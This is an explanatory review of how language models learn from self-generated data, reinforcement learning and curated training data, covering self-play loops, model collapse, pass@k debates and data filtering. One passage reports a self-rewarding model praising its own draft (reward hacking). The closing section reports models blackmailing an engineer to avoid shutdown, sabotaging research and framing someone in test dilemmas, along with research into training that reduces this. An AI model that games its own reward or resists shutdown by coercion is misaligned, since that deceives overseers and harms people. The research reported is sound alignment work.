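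Another way to bring in outside judgement is to let models judge each other. In *Co-RL*, Li (2026) trained several models at once, each with rewards that came from the others. The models shared no weights, and training was more stable when they differed in family and size. Average gains on seven text benchmarks ranged from 3.0% to 8.6%, matching or exceeding those of methods that used answer keys. The models were given no correct answers, but each was judged by others, and models with different training are less likely to make the same mistakes. They can also contain different knowledge, so learning is no longer limited to what a single model's weights hold.

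### Loops that write their own questions

In all these experiments, people still chose the questions. Several newer systems also generate the questions, and they differ in whether anything outside the model checks the answers.

| System | Who writes the questions | What decides which answers to reinforce | Outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model | Running code | Yes |
| R-Zero | A second, "proposer" model | Majority vote of the solver | No |
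| G-Zero | A second, "proposer" model | Preference for answers written with a hint | No |

Absolute Zero (2025) has a model invent reasoning tasks as computer code and then solve them. Qi and colleagues note that a program that runs the code confirms that the task is valid and the answer is right. The name refers to the absence of human-written training questions. The system still depends on a programming language whose rules people designed, much as AlphaGo Zero depended on the rules of Go.

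R-Zero, also from 2025, trains a proposer to write questions and a solver to answer them. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver is about 50% confident. This target suits GRPO, whose updates are largest when half the attempts succeed. It is less suited to majority voting, because the most common answer may well be wrong when the solver's answers are evenly divided. Badly posed questions also divide the solver's answers, so the proposer can be rewarded for writing them.

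Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Questioning the Questions*, which examines why such loops decline. The share of invalid questions grew each round, and filtering questions by the consistency of the solver's answers increased it further. The questions also became repetitive. Existing methods for maintaining variety compared the questions' wording, so they missed questions that were mathematically the same but phrased differently. The researchers' remedy, R-Quest, trains the solver to reject invalid questions and uses a frozen copy of the base model to compare pairs of questions. Because this copy is frozen, it can't drift along with the models in training.

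Majority voting needs answers that either match or don't, so it can't judge an essay. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, get around this with hints. A proposer writes a question and a hint, and a second model, the generator, answers once without the hint and once with it. The proposer's reward depends on how far the hint changes the generator's view of its first answer:

δ = average over tokens of [log P(token without hint) − log P(token with hint)]

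If the hint halves the probability of every token in the first answer, say from 50% to 25%, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. An easy question or an empty hint gives a value near zero. The generator then trains to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint. The aim is for it to write similar answers later without the hint.

The weak point is that δ measures how much a hint changes an answer, not whether it improves it, and a misleading hint can change an answer as much as a helpful one. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method comes close to the best possible model, but only if the hinted answers are better most of the time. They report gains of 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 5.21 points on AIME 2025, or about one and a half of its 30 problems.

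Huang and colleagues also had to block several shortcuts by hand. They penalise hints longer than about 200 characters and questions that resemble others in the same batch. They also train the generator only on the half of the pairs with the lower δ, because larger shifts could make training unstable. G-Zero uses no human-written questions or answers, but it relies on people having anticipated these problems.

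### Drift when nothing is correct

A small experiment from October 2026, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), used an extreme form of closed loop. It trained Qwen3.5-2B for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts, most of them about the model itself. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and GRPO used that number. The rating was rewarded only for being a valid number, so the training did not directly push the model to rate itself more highly.

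Zhong ran this training 60 times with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have human-like feelings, one wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense, and one repeatedly described its answer as a complete draft worth "a full Band 10/10". Before training, the model always identified itself correctly as Qwen3.5. Afterwards, one version called itself "the Guardian Angel of China" and some called themselves Llama-3.

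Small random differences in the early ratings could grow because there were no correct answers to bring the runs back together. Zhong calls the work "mostly a toy project", and a model this small may drift more easily than a large one. Many of the trained models answered yes to almost any question, so their claims about feelings mean little. The last example, the model that praised its own draft, is a mild case of reward hacking. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) warns of the same risk in more serious settings, because a model that evaluates itself gains some control over its own reward.

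### Model collapse

The best-known warning about training on generated data is "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data", which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained each generation of a model on text from the one before, with no step for judging that text. The models got worse, losing the rarer parts of the original data first.

Sampling explains much of this. Suppose 1% of the documents a model writes mention a certain dialect, and a new model trains on 100 of them. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the dialect is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, neither the new model nor its successors can learn about the dialect. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer things. Other errors build up in the same way, because each model trains on the previous one's mistakes.

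Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that this result depends on throwing the old data away. If each generation trains on the original human data plus everything generated since, the damage stays limited. The difference is easiest to see in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. When new data replaces old, each generation adds a full helping of error, so after ten generations the error is about ten times what it was after the first. When the data accumulates, the second batch is only half of the total, the third only a third, and so on. The errors they add shrink with the square of these shares:

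1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The error never exceeds 1.64 times its original size, however many generations follow. Keeping the human data therefore prevents collapse in this setting, but doesn't make the model better than one trained on the human data alone.

Generated data has to be selected by something if it is to improve a model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) again analyses linear regression, but adds a verifier that filters the generated data before each round. Whether the model improves depends on how much data it generates and on how strict and how biased the verifier is. A stricter verifier removes more random error, but if it is consistently wrong in one direction, it also pulls the model that way. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies the same trade-off without any new real answers, and varies the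 verifier's strictness according to the size of the model's initial errors.

In a closed loop, the model verifies its own training data, so its consistent mistakes pass through the filter. Its answers also lose some variety, even when average accuracy rises. Song and colleagues found that repeated rounds increased the share of problems their models solved within a few attempts but reduced the share they solved at least once in many attempts. They suggest that the models rejected correct but unusual answers and so stopped producing them.

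Developers who train on generated text at scale don't usually do so in the way that causes the worst collapse. The K2 Team, for example, included synthetic text in a mixture chosen for its predicted benchmark scores. Those benchmarks have known answers, so they gave the team an outside check on the mixture even where nothing checked the individual documents.

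## Whether training on checked answers adds abilities

A model trained on answers it checks itself can approve wrong ones and learn to repeat them. An outside check prevents most of this, and models trained with one usually improve more. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

### Keeping the answers that pass

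One of the simplest recipes comes from *STaR* (2022), whose name is short for Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs problems with known answers, but only a handful of worked solutions:

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem.
2. A filter compares the answers with the key and keeps the reasoning that led to correct ones.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, it sees the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it.
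4. Fine-tuning trains the model on the reasoning from both steps, and the cycle starts again with the improved model.

If the model solves 300 of 1,000 problems and, after seeing the answers, writes usable reasoning for 400 more, it trains on 700 solutions in its own words. GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, but STaR can use such problems because of step 3. The drawback is that the model may work backwards from the answer and write reasoning it could not have found unaided.

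The summary in *Generative Reward Models* (2024) makes clear that the filter checks only the final answer. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses will pass half the time, so a lot of bad reasoning gets into the training data. *STaR* lists this as a limitation, along with the need for a model that starts out better than chance. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, couldn't begin to improve this way even on arithmetic.

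### Counting success over many attempts

A rise in single-attempt accuracy can't show whether a model has gained an ability or become more reliable. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 2% chance of success per attempt, the model has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 8 attempts (pass@8) and about a 92% chance in 128 (pass@128). If the chance per attempt is zero, pass@k stays at zero however large k is. A base model's pass@k at a large k therefore estimates everything it can do, including what it rarely does.

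Training can raise single-attempt accuracy while reducing the number of problems a model can solve at all. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 80 problems on any attempt and no chance of solving another 20. Its single-attempt accuracy across all 100 is 8%, but with 128 attempts at each problem it solves nearly all 80. If training raises its chance to 80% on 60 of the 80 problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, accuracy rises to 48%, but the model can now solve at most 60 problems, however many attempts it gets.

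The measure has two weaknesses. A model may reach the right answer by luck, which becomes more likely with more attempts. A model that fails 128 times may also still have some ability, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail all 128 about 28% of the time.

### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model's solve rate with 128 attempts per problem was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems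 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, gradually fell.

Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read its correct answers to the 25 school arithmetic problems it found hardest, and for 24 of those problems, at least one answer contained valid reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing is very unlikely to produce code that passes every test. The trained models' answers were also less varied, but raising their randomness to the base model's level closed only part of the gap.

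Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's solutions were already plausible to the base model. They used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the answers the base model was most likely to write. The researchers conclude that the reasoning was already in the base model. This evidence is weaker than the pass@k results, partly because it comes from only two AIME problems. Perplexity also averages over tokens, which can hide the few choices that matter. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token solution each have a probability of 1%, they raise its perplexity by less than 5%, but the chance of the model choosing all ten is one in 10²⁰.

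Distillation, meaning fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, did add ability. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. This fits the design view, because the ability came from another model's data.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) found the same crossover with a version of STaR. The tasks resembled a spreadsheet's automatic fill feature. A 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model saw two examples of a text transformation and had to write a short program that would also handle examples it hadn't seen. An exact interpreter checked the programs, and the model trained only on its own successes, without help from a stronger model.

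| Tasks and number of attempts | Before self-training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks, 8 attempts | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier tasks, 64 attempts | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder tasks, 8 attempts | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder tasks, 64 attempts | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The original model also did better at 64 attempts in the other three training runs. The average gain fell from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on the easier tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones. Strozzi concludes that self-training made rare successes common without extending what the model could do. The experiment covered only one model, one kind of task and two rounds, and the method had no way to encourage unusual attempts.

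### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer reinforcement learning would change the result. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that it could. According to Strozzi's summary, prolonged training on a wide range of tasks raised pass@k at every number of attempts. The trained model solved problems that the base model never solved, including graph-colouring problems of sizes it hadn't trained on.

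ProRL limited how far the model could move from a reference version, but periodically replaced that reference with a newer one. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), scores on programming problems dropped sharply when the researchers simply extended one run. In other cases, progress stalled as the model suddenly moved away from its reference. Replacing the reference and clearing the optimiser's stored state, the running record it uses to adjust each update, allowed training to make progress again. Results from a short run, or from a long one without such resets, may therefore underestimate what reinforcement learning can add.

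Strozzi questions how well a score of zero shows that the base model lacked an ability. In the text-transformation tasks, every category with no successes had five or fewer tasks. When Strozzi measured the same categories on more tasks, the model solved 5–38% of them. A claim that training added an ability therefore needs evidence of many failed attempts by the base model on many problems. This result doesn't refute ProRL, which used different tasks.

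### Combining skills

A model can also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* with invented biographies, whose facts couldn't have appeared in pretraining. They taught a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to recall facts it had trained on and, separately, to use facts supplied in the prompt. The combined task required both skills. For example, to give the occupation of a chief editor's business partner, the model might have to find the editor in the prompt and recall who the partner was.

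After fine-tuning on the two skills separately, the model answered only 24–35% of questions that combined them, depending on how unfamiliar the questions were. Reinforcement learning on combined questions nearly doubled its scores, and the resulting model stayed well ahead of the earlier version even when each had 512 attempts per question. The same reinforcement learning worked much less well when the model had first learned only one of the skills.

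Starting with worked examples of the combined task was less useful, giving 90% accuracy on familiar kinds of question but only 18% on questions that involved new relationships. Reinforcement learning added little to this model, and the version from before reinforcement learning did as well when each had 32 attempts at a question. Whether the same algorithm added an ability or only made the model more reliable at what it could already do therefore depended on the earlier fine-tuning.

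Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used the number puzzle Countdown in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* For example, a puzzle might give the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, which can be reached with 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers, then tested them on larger ones. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the models solved 68–75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41–45% of those with six.

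Park and colleagues also removed every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C or its four-number extensions from the training data. The smallest model learned to use these patterns anyway. The base models could already write such expressions, but very rarely produced them for the puzzles that needed them, so the model may have mostly learned when to use a pattern. Expressions such as A/(B − C/D) remained difficult, because the model has to commit to the first division before working out the complicated denominator.

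Other experiments found that combining skills was harder:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill. They rarely managed problems that needed two skills together, and accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.
- He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to update data structures such as lists and search trees. Practice on single operations did little for sequences of operations, while practice on sequences improved both.
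- *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped greatly if the model had earlier seen examples of two-part chains. Without those examples it did nothing, although the model could solve each part separately.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models practised. A model trained on one operation at a time never practises carrying a result into the next step, and its errors accumulate when it has to. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes 20 steps correctly only about 36% of the time. Training on combined problems works better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy on three-part problems to 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training on ordinary problems.

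*Select and Improve* is harder to explain this way because its model did practise on combined problems. Its result also conflicts with work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine text operations it knew separately. A likely reason for the difference is the starting success rate. Cheng and colleagues' model already answered about a quarter of even the least familiar combined questions, so there were correct answers to reward. When a model almost never completes a chain, GRPO has almost no correct answers to reinforce.

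### When the pretraining data is known

Most of these studies start from models whose pretraining data outsiders can't inspect, so an ability that seems new may have come from pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch. These were small models, with 100 million weights, pretrained on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic word problems.

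The researchers at Carnegie Mellon University set each problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it required. They could also write the same problem as a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran GRPO four times from the same base model, using problems with 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations, and tested the results at three levels:

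| Operations in the test problem | Base model with 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Solves nearly all | Raises single-attempt accuracy but not pass@128 |
| 11–14 | Solves some | Raises pass@128 when training uses problems at this level |
| 15–20 | Solves almost none | Raises pass@128 when training uses problems with 11–14 operations |

Training on well-chosen problems raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points. The best problems were ones the model usually failed but sometimes solved. Easier problems left it little to learn, and it solved much harder ones too rarely to learn from them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest choosing problems that a model fails on one attempt but solves within many, and repeating the selection as the model improves.

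These results can explain why earlier studies disagreed. Yue and colleagues tested their models on ordinary mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, so the base models could already solve most of the problems that reinforcement learning might have taught them to solve. Studies that found new abilities often used unusual puzzles, where the base model had more to learn. This explanation is plausible for large models too, but nobody can confirm it without knowing what data those models were pretrained on.

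#### How much must pretraining supply?

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how much pretraining the model had on one kind of story. The pretrained model had seen problems of every difficulty in a familiar setting, but only the simplest, two-operation problems in a rare one. Reinforcement learning then used problems with up to 20 operations, split equally between the two settings.

When the rare setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to it. At 1%, the model learned to solve even the hardest problems there, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. Pretraining had to cover the basics of the setting, but it didn't have to include worked examples of difficult problems in it. Some of the model's solutions to harder problems also had structures unlike those it had learned in the familiar setting.

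The 1% threshold may not be a general rule. One per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, far more text than exists on many specialised subjects. A larger model might need a smaller share, or the threshold might depend on the absolute amount of text. The experiment didn't separate these possibilities.

#### Mid-training and reinforcement learning

The study also compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both of which used problems with 11–14 operations. Mid-training showed the model complete solutions, while reinforcement learning had it attempt each problem six times. The researchers estimated that one problem in reinforcement learning used as much computing as 20,480 tokens of mid-training.

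On problems with 11–14 operations, spending 80% of the compute on mid-training and 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy. On harder problems, the reverse split worked better, and mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points.

This is good evidence that mid-training prepares a model for reinforcement learning, as both the design and pretraining views predict. However, the comparison equalises computing but not information, because a worked solution shows the model what to do at each step, while the reward depends only on how the whole attempt turned out. Mid-training may therefore have a smaller advantage in subjects where good worked solutions are scarce.

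#### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Finally, Zhang, Neubig and Yue tried rewarding correct reasoning alongside the final answer. The best mixture was

R = 0.2 × (answer correct) + 0.8 × (share of steps correct)

An attempt that reached the right answer with only half its steps correct would earn 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 instead of 1. A stricter version gave no reward unless every step was correct. Rewarding the steps raised single-attempt accuracy by 4–5% on problems with 15–20 operations and reduced structural errors in the reasoning.

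Some of this gain was to be expected, because the test also required every step to be correct, so the new reward was closer to what the researchers measured. They could check each step automatically because they had generated the problems. Outside such artificial tasks, people usually need another way to judge the reasoning.

The whole study has a similar limitation. Its difficult problems mostly require longer chains of familiar arithmetic, and Cheng and colleagues argue that extending a familiar kind of reasoning only narrowly tests whether a model has learned a new skill. The study shows that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond what its base version solves in 128 attempts. It leaves open the harder question of whether reinforcement learning can produce a kind of reasoning with no precursor in pretraining.

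### The choices that matter within an answer

Another way to find out what reinforcement learning adds is to look at which words it changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated each answer using two models together, the base version of Qwen3-4B and a version they had trained with GRPO. At each step, they compared the two models' top-ranked next tokens. The base model wrote the token unless these differed, in which case they inserted the trained model's choice and continued from there.

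The preferences differed at only about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, single-attempt accuracy was 10.0% for the base model, 19.3% for the trained model and 18.4% for the combination, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

The trained model chose only a small percentage of the tokens, but the combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so it chose about 250 in each. Every choice also changed the text that the base model continued, and the answers became nearly twice as long as the base model's own. The base model could evidently write most of a good solution, but only with repeated corrections to its direction.

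The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem". Making the base model start with just the word "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which achieved 35% of the full gain from training. This supports the pretraining view, since one word can't teach a model mathematics. The word may prompt a more careful style of answer that the model had already learned.

The later choices contributed more, adding another 5.2 points after the same opening, and simple rules couldn't reproduce them. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. When a rule forced the base model to write "Wait" at set points, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. The same word greatly helped models fix errors in *Self-Correction Bench*, but the researcher inserted it immediately after a mistake, whereas on ordinary problems a model also has to detect when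 something has gone wrong.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested whether strengthening the base model's existing preferences would be enough. Their method favoured whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so if the only two possible answers had probabilities of 60% and 40%, these would become about 84% and 16%. It recovered 18–27% of the gain on the easier MATH-500 problems but gave no consistent improvement on AIME. The sampling method may explain part of the failure, because it left more answers repetitive or unfinished. Even so, the result suggests that an answer key can strengthen a correct solution the model rarely produces, whereas sharpening in a closed loop would make that solution even rarer.

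The combination also kept more of the base model's variety:

| Share of AIME problems solved | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's advantage over the base model disappeared by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found in other models. But the combination solved 6.1 percentage points more of the problems than the trained model, so the trained model had learned useful choices even though its pass@256 hadn't improved. A model that has learned something useful can still have a low pass@k because its attempts have become less varied.

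The combination's lead over the base model is less certain, because the margin of error includes zero. The experiment also doesn't show that training created solutions the base model could never have found, as Zhang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Larger models and unsolved problems

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 35 billion weights. Tang and colleagues repeated the pass@k test during the early training of *Ring-Zero*'s trillion-weight model, allowing 1,024 attempts at each problem. With that many attempts, a model that succeeds only about once in 1,500 tries has an even chance of solving a problem at least once.

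Tang and colleagues found that pass@1024 rose at first, then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. They interpret this as a period of discovery followed by sharpening. Yue and colleagues instead saw pass@256 fall steadily in a much smaller model, although the two studies also used different training data and methods.

Some of the early rise could come from the model learning to work through problems at length rather than learning new mathematics. The base model tended to give short answers and rarely wrote out its reasoning. Tang and colleagues describe the discovered abilities as dormant and regard pretraining as an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

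By late 2026, models were solving problems that no human had solved. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems, Retraction Watch reported in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts". OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in "New Math from OpenAI" that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9%. About 45% of the papers came with code for checking the proof by computer, according to the Xena Project's November post "...and the proof is checked in Lean".

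These results show that a trained model can go beyond the solutions in its training text, which is strong evidence against the idea that learning from human writing limits a model to what people have already worked out. They don't show which part of the training was responsible. The model could have learned the necessary techniques in pretraining or mid-training, and reinforcement learning could have taught it to combine them. Long reasoning while answering could also have made a large difference.

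Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same problems to the base model and to versions from each later stage, with equal computing and many attempts for each. A proof checker could count the successes without an answer key. The finished model's results alone can't show which explanation is right.

Sharpening might even be enough to explain some of the new proofs. Suppose a proof depends on 50 choices, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about one in a quadrillion, so it would almost certainly fail in k attempts for any realistic value of k. If training made each step more reliable, raising the chance of a correct choice to 98%, the model would complete the proof about 36% of the time.

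## How much the choice of training data decides

Whether reinforcement learning gave a model new abilities depended heavily on the problems used in that training and the data used in earlier training, both of which people control. To measure how much these choices matter, researchers change the data and keep the model, the training method and the amount of computing the same.

### How a quality filter works

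Most pretraining text comes from the web, usually from a public archive called Common Crawl. The archive contains a lot of spam, repeated pages and garbled text, so developers filter it. They typically apply simple rules, such as a minimum word count, then remove duplicates and use a small model to score the remaining pages.

*EngGPT2* (2026) describes the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. A large language model, Llama 3 70B, produced 450,000 ratings of pages' educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. A smaller model learned to predict these ratings and scored every page in the unfiltered collection. Keeping only pages with a score of at least 3 removed about 92% of the text.

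Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared filters under controlled conditions. They assembled 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and fixed the training recipe for each model size, so that only the data varied. The filter that worked best was also one of the simplest. It learned from about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half a random sample of ordinary web pages. From these it derived a weight for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. To score a new page, the filter combines the weights into a total s and converts that into the probability that the page belongs with the good examples:

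P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A page with a total of 2 scores about 88%, and one with a total of −2 scores about 12%. The researchers kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores.

A filter like this only measures how closely a page's wording resembles the good examples, not whether the page is true or well argued, so a lot depends on who picks those examples. Li, Fang and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights on text chosen in several ways. The scores below are averages over 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect result.

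| Examples labelled as good text | Pages kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to instructions, plus popular explanations from Reddit | Top 10% | 41.0 |
| The same | Top 15% | 39.8 |
| The same | Top 20% | 38.7 |
| A mixture of Wikipedia, web pages and books | Top 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | Top 10% | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages | Top 10% | 34.7 |

Changing the examples of good text moved the score by up to 6.3 points, although every model had the same design and trained on the same number of tokens. Informal explanations and answers to instructions worked better as examples than Wikipedia did. People's ratings of quality were of limited help in finding good training data. In tests with a smaller model, adding reputable sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers raised the scores of three weaker web collections but lowered the score of the best one by 1.2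 points.

The researchers chose their filter by training models on differently filtered data and testing them, so the tests strongly influenced the data. Their final model did less well on code and mathematics, which they attribute to their focus on language understanding.

Newer collections have improved on DataComp-LM's by smaller amounts. In *FLUX* (2026), a 3-billion-weight model averaged 51.9 across nine benchmarks, compared with 50.5 for a model trained on the same amount of text from that collection. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of about 1.8 points over the same collection, partly from discarding less. One common rule removes pages with too few letters, which catches garbled text but also pages full of formulas. The usual rules would have kept 32.6% of the pages that reached them. The researchers dropped five rules, relaxed three and exempted pages about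 mathematics, science and code, which raised the share to 87.3%.

### When filtering stops helping

With the amounts of computing that researchers normally use, training on filtered text works better than training on unfiltered text. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models from scratch on 172 billion tokens, and those given filtered text did better on eight tasks than those given a random sample. But this kind of comparison assumes that text is plentiful. A developer with enough computing to use up the good pages has to choose between training on them again and training on worse ones.

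Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied that choice on a small scale in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models on each version for as many passes as were useful. The strictest filter kept about 2% of the sample, or 14 million tokens. A 10-billion-token training run would go through those 14 million tokens about 700 times and the unfiltered sample 15 times.

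The smallest model, with 15 million weights, did better with most of the five filtered versions than with the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million weights or more eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any filtered version. Larger models could even benefit from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", and a large enough model can learn from that without starting to write in random order.

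Text that looks reliable but is wrong should still do harm. A model will probably learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it is trained on that claim often enough. Mohri and colleagues found little text of this kind in a brief check of Common Crawl. In a set of astronomy questions, an average of about two of the pages they examined per question supported the right answer, and 0.14 contradicted it.

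These results support the experience view, and the paper's title refers to Sutton's essay. Choosing data by human judgement helped at a small scale but hurt at a larger one. However, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would beat training on a standard filtered version only at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest existing training runs. That estimate extrapolates from samples of up to 10 billion tokens to an archive 24,000 times larger. They also mainly measured how well models predicted text, rather than how well they solved problems. Developers therefore still have good reason to filter their data.

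### A thousand examples

Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining, so people can choose the examples one by one. *LIMA* (2023), which proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, trained a model on 1,000 selected examples and got good answers to a wide range of requests. In 2025, *LIMO* and *s1* applied the same idea to reasoning with about a thousand examples each.

*LIMA* acknowledges two drawbacks. Preparing its training examples takes a lot of mental effort, which makes the approach hard to scale up. The model was also less robust than commercial ones, and an unlucky sample during generation or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

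A thousand examples may also be too few for less familiar tasks. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean company Upstage taught a 102-billion-weight model to use software tools. Upstage generated about 339,000 simulated tasks and conversations, totalling 4.3 billion tokens. Training on these brought the model to 60 points on a benchmark for AI agents, before any reinforcement learning on such tasks. The two projects differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the pretraining view would predict the difference, because web text contains many examples of people answering questions and far fewer complete records of an agent calling tools and recovering from errors.

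### Examples that explain the reasons

Training data can also determine whether a model behaves well or badly when it is capable of both. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training data that would stop this. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then measured how often the resulting models resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

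| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Claude faces a similar dilemma and behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Claude behaved well in every training example about similar dilemmas, so the fall from 15% to 3% came from how it explained itself. To get fuller explanations, the researchers gave Claude an instruction about ethics while it wrote the answers, then deleted the instruction before training. The results were similar when they cut every training set to 8,000 examples.

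The advice data worked as well as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times its size. It resembled the test much less, since the user faced the dilemma and Claude only had to discuss it. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice behaved better than those trained on either set of dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model trained partly on artificial dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on examples close to a test can therefore improve the score without fixing the underlying problem, and it makes the test less useful for detecting that problem.

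Claude also wrote the advice data. In the last step, it rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of 1%. Asking a model to revise its answer often fails because the model has no new information, but here each revision could draw on the constitution, which people had written.

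Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on ordinary documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one test, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents didn't target blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. In a related experiment, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models trained on different documents and then given identical fine-tuning adopted different values.

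OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing to behave well, a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither set. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed as expected. In more realistic conversations, the first two copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On agent tasks, the three showed no clear difference.

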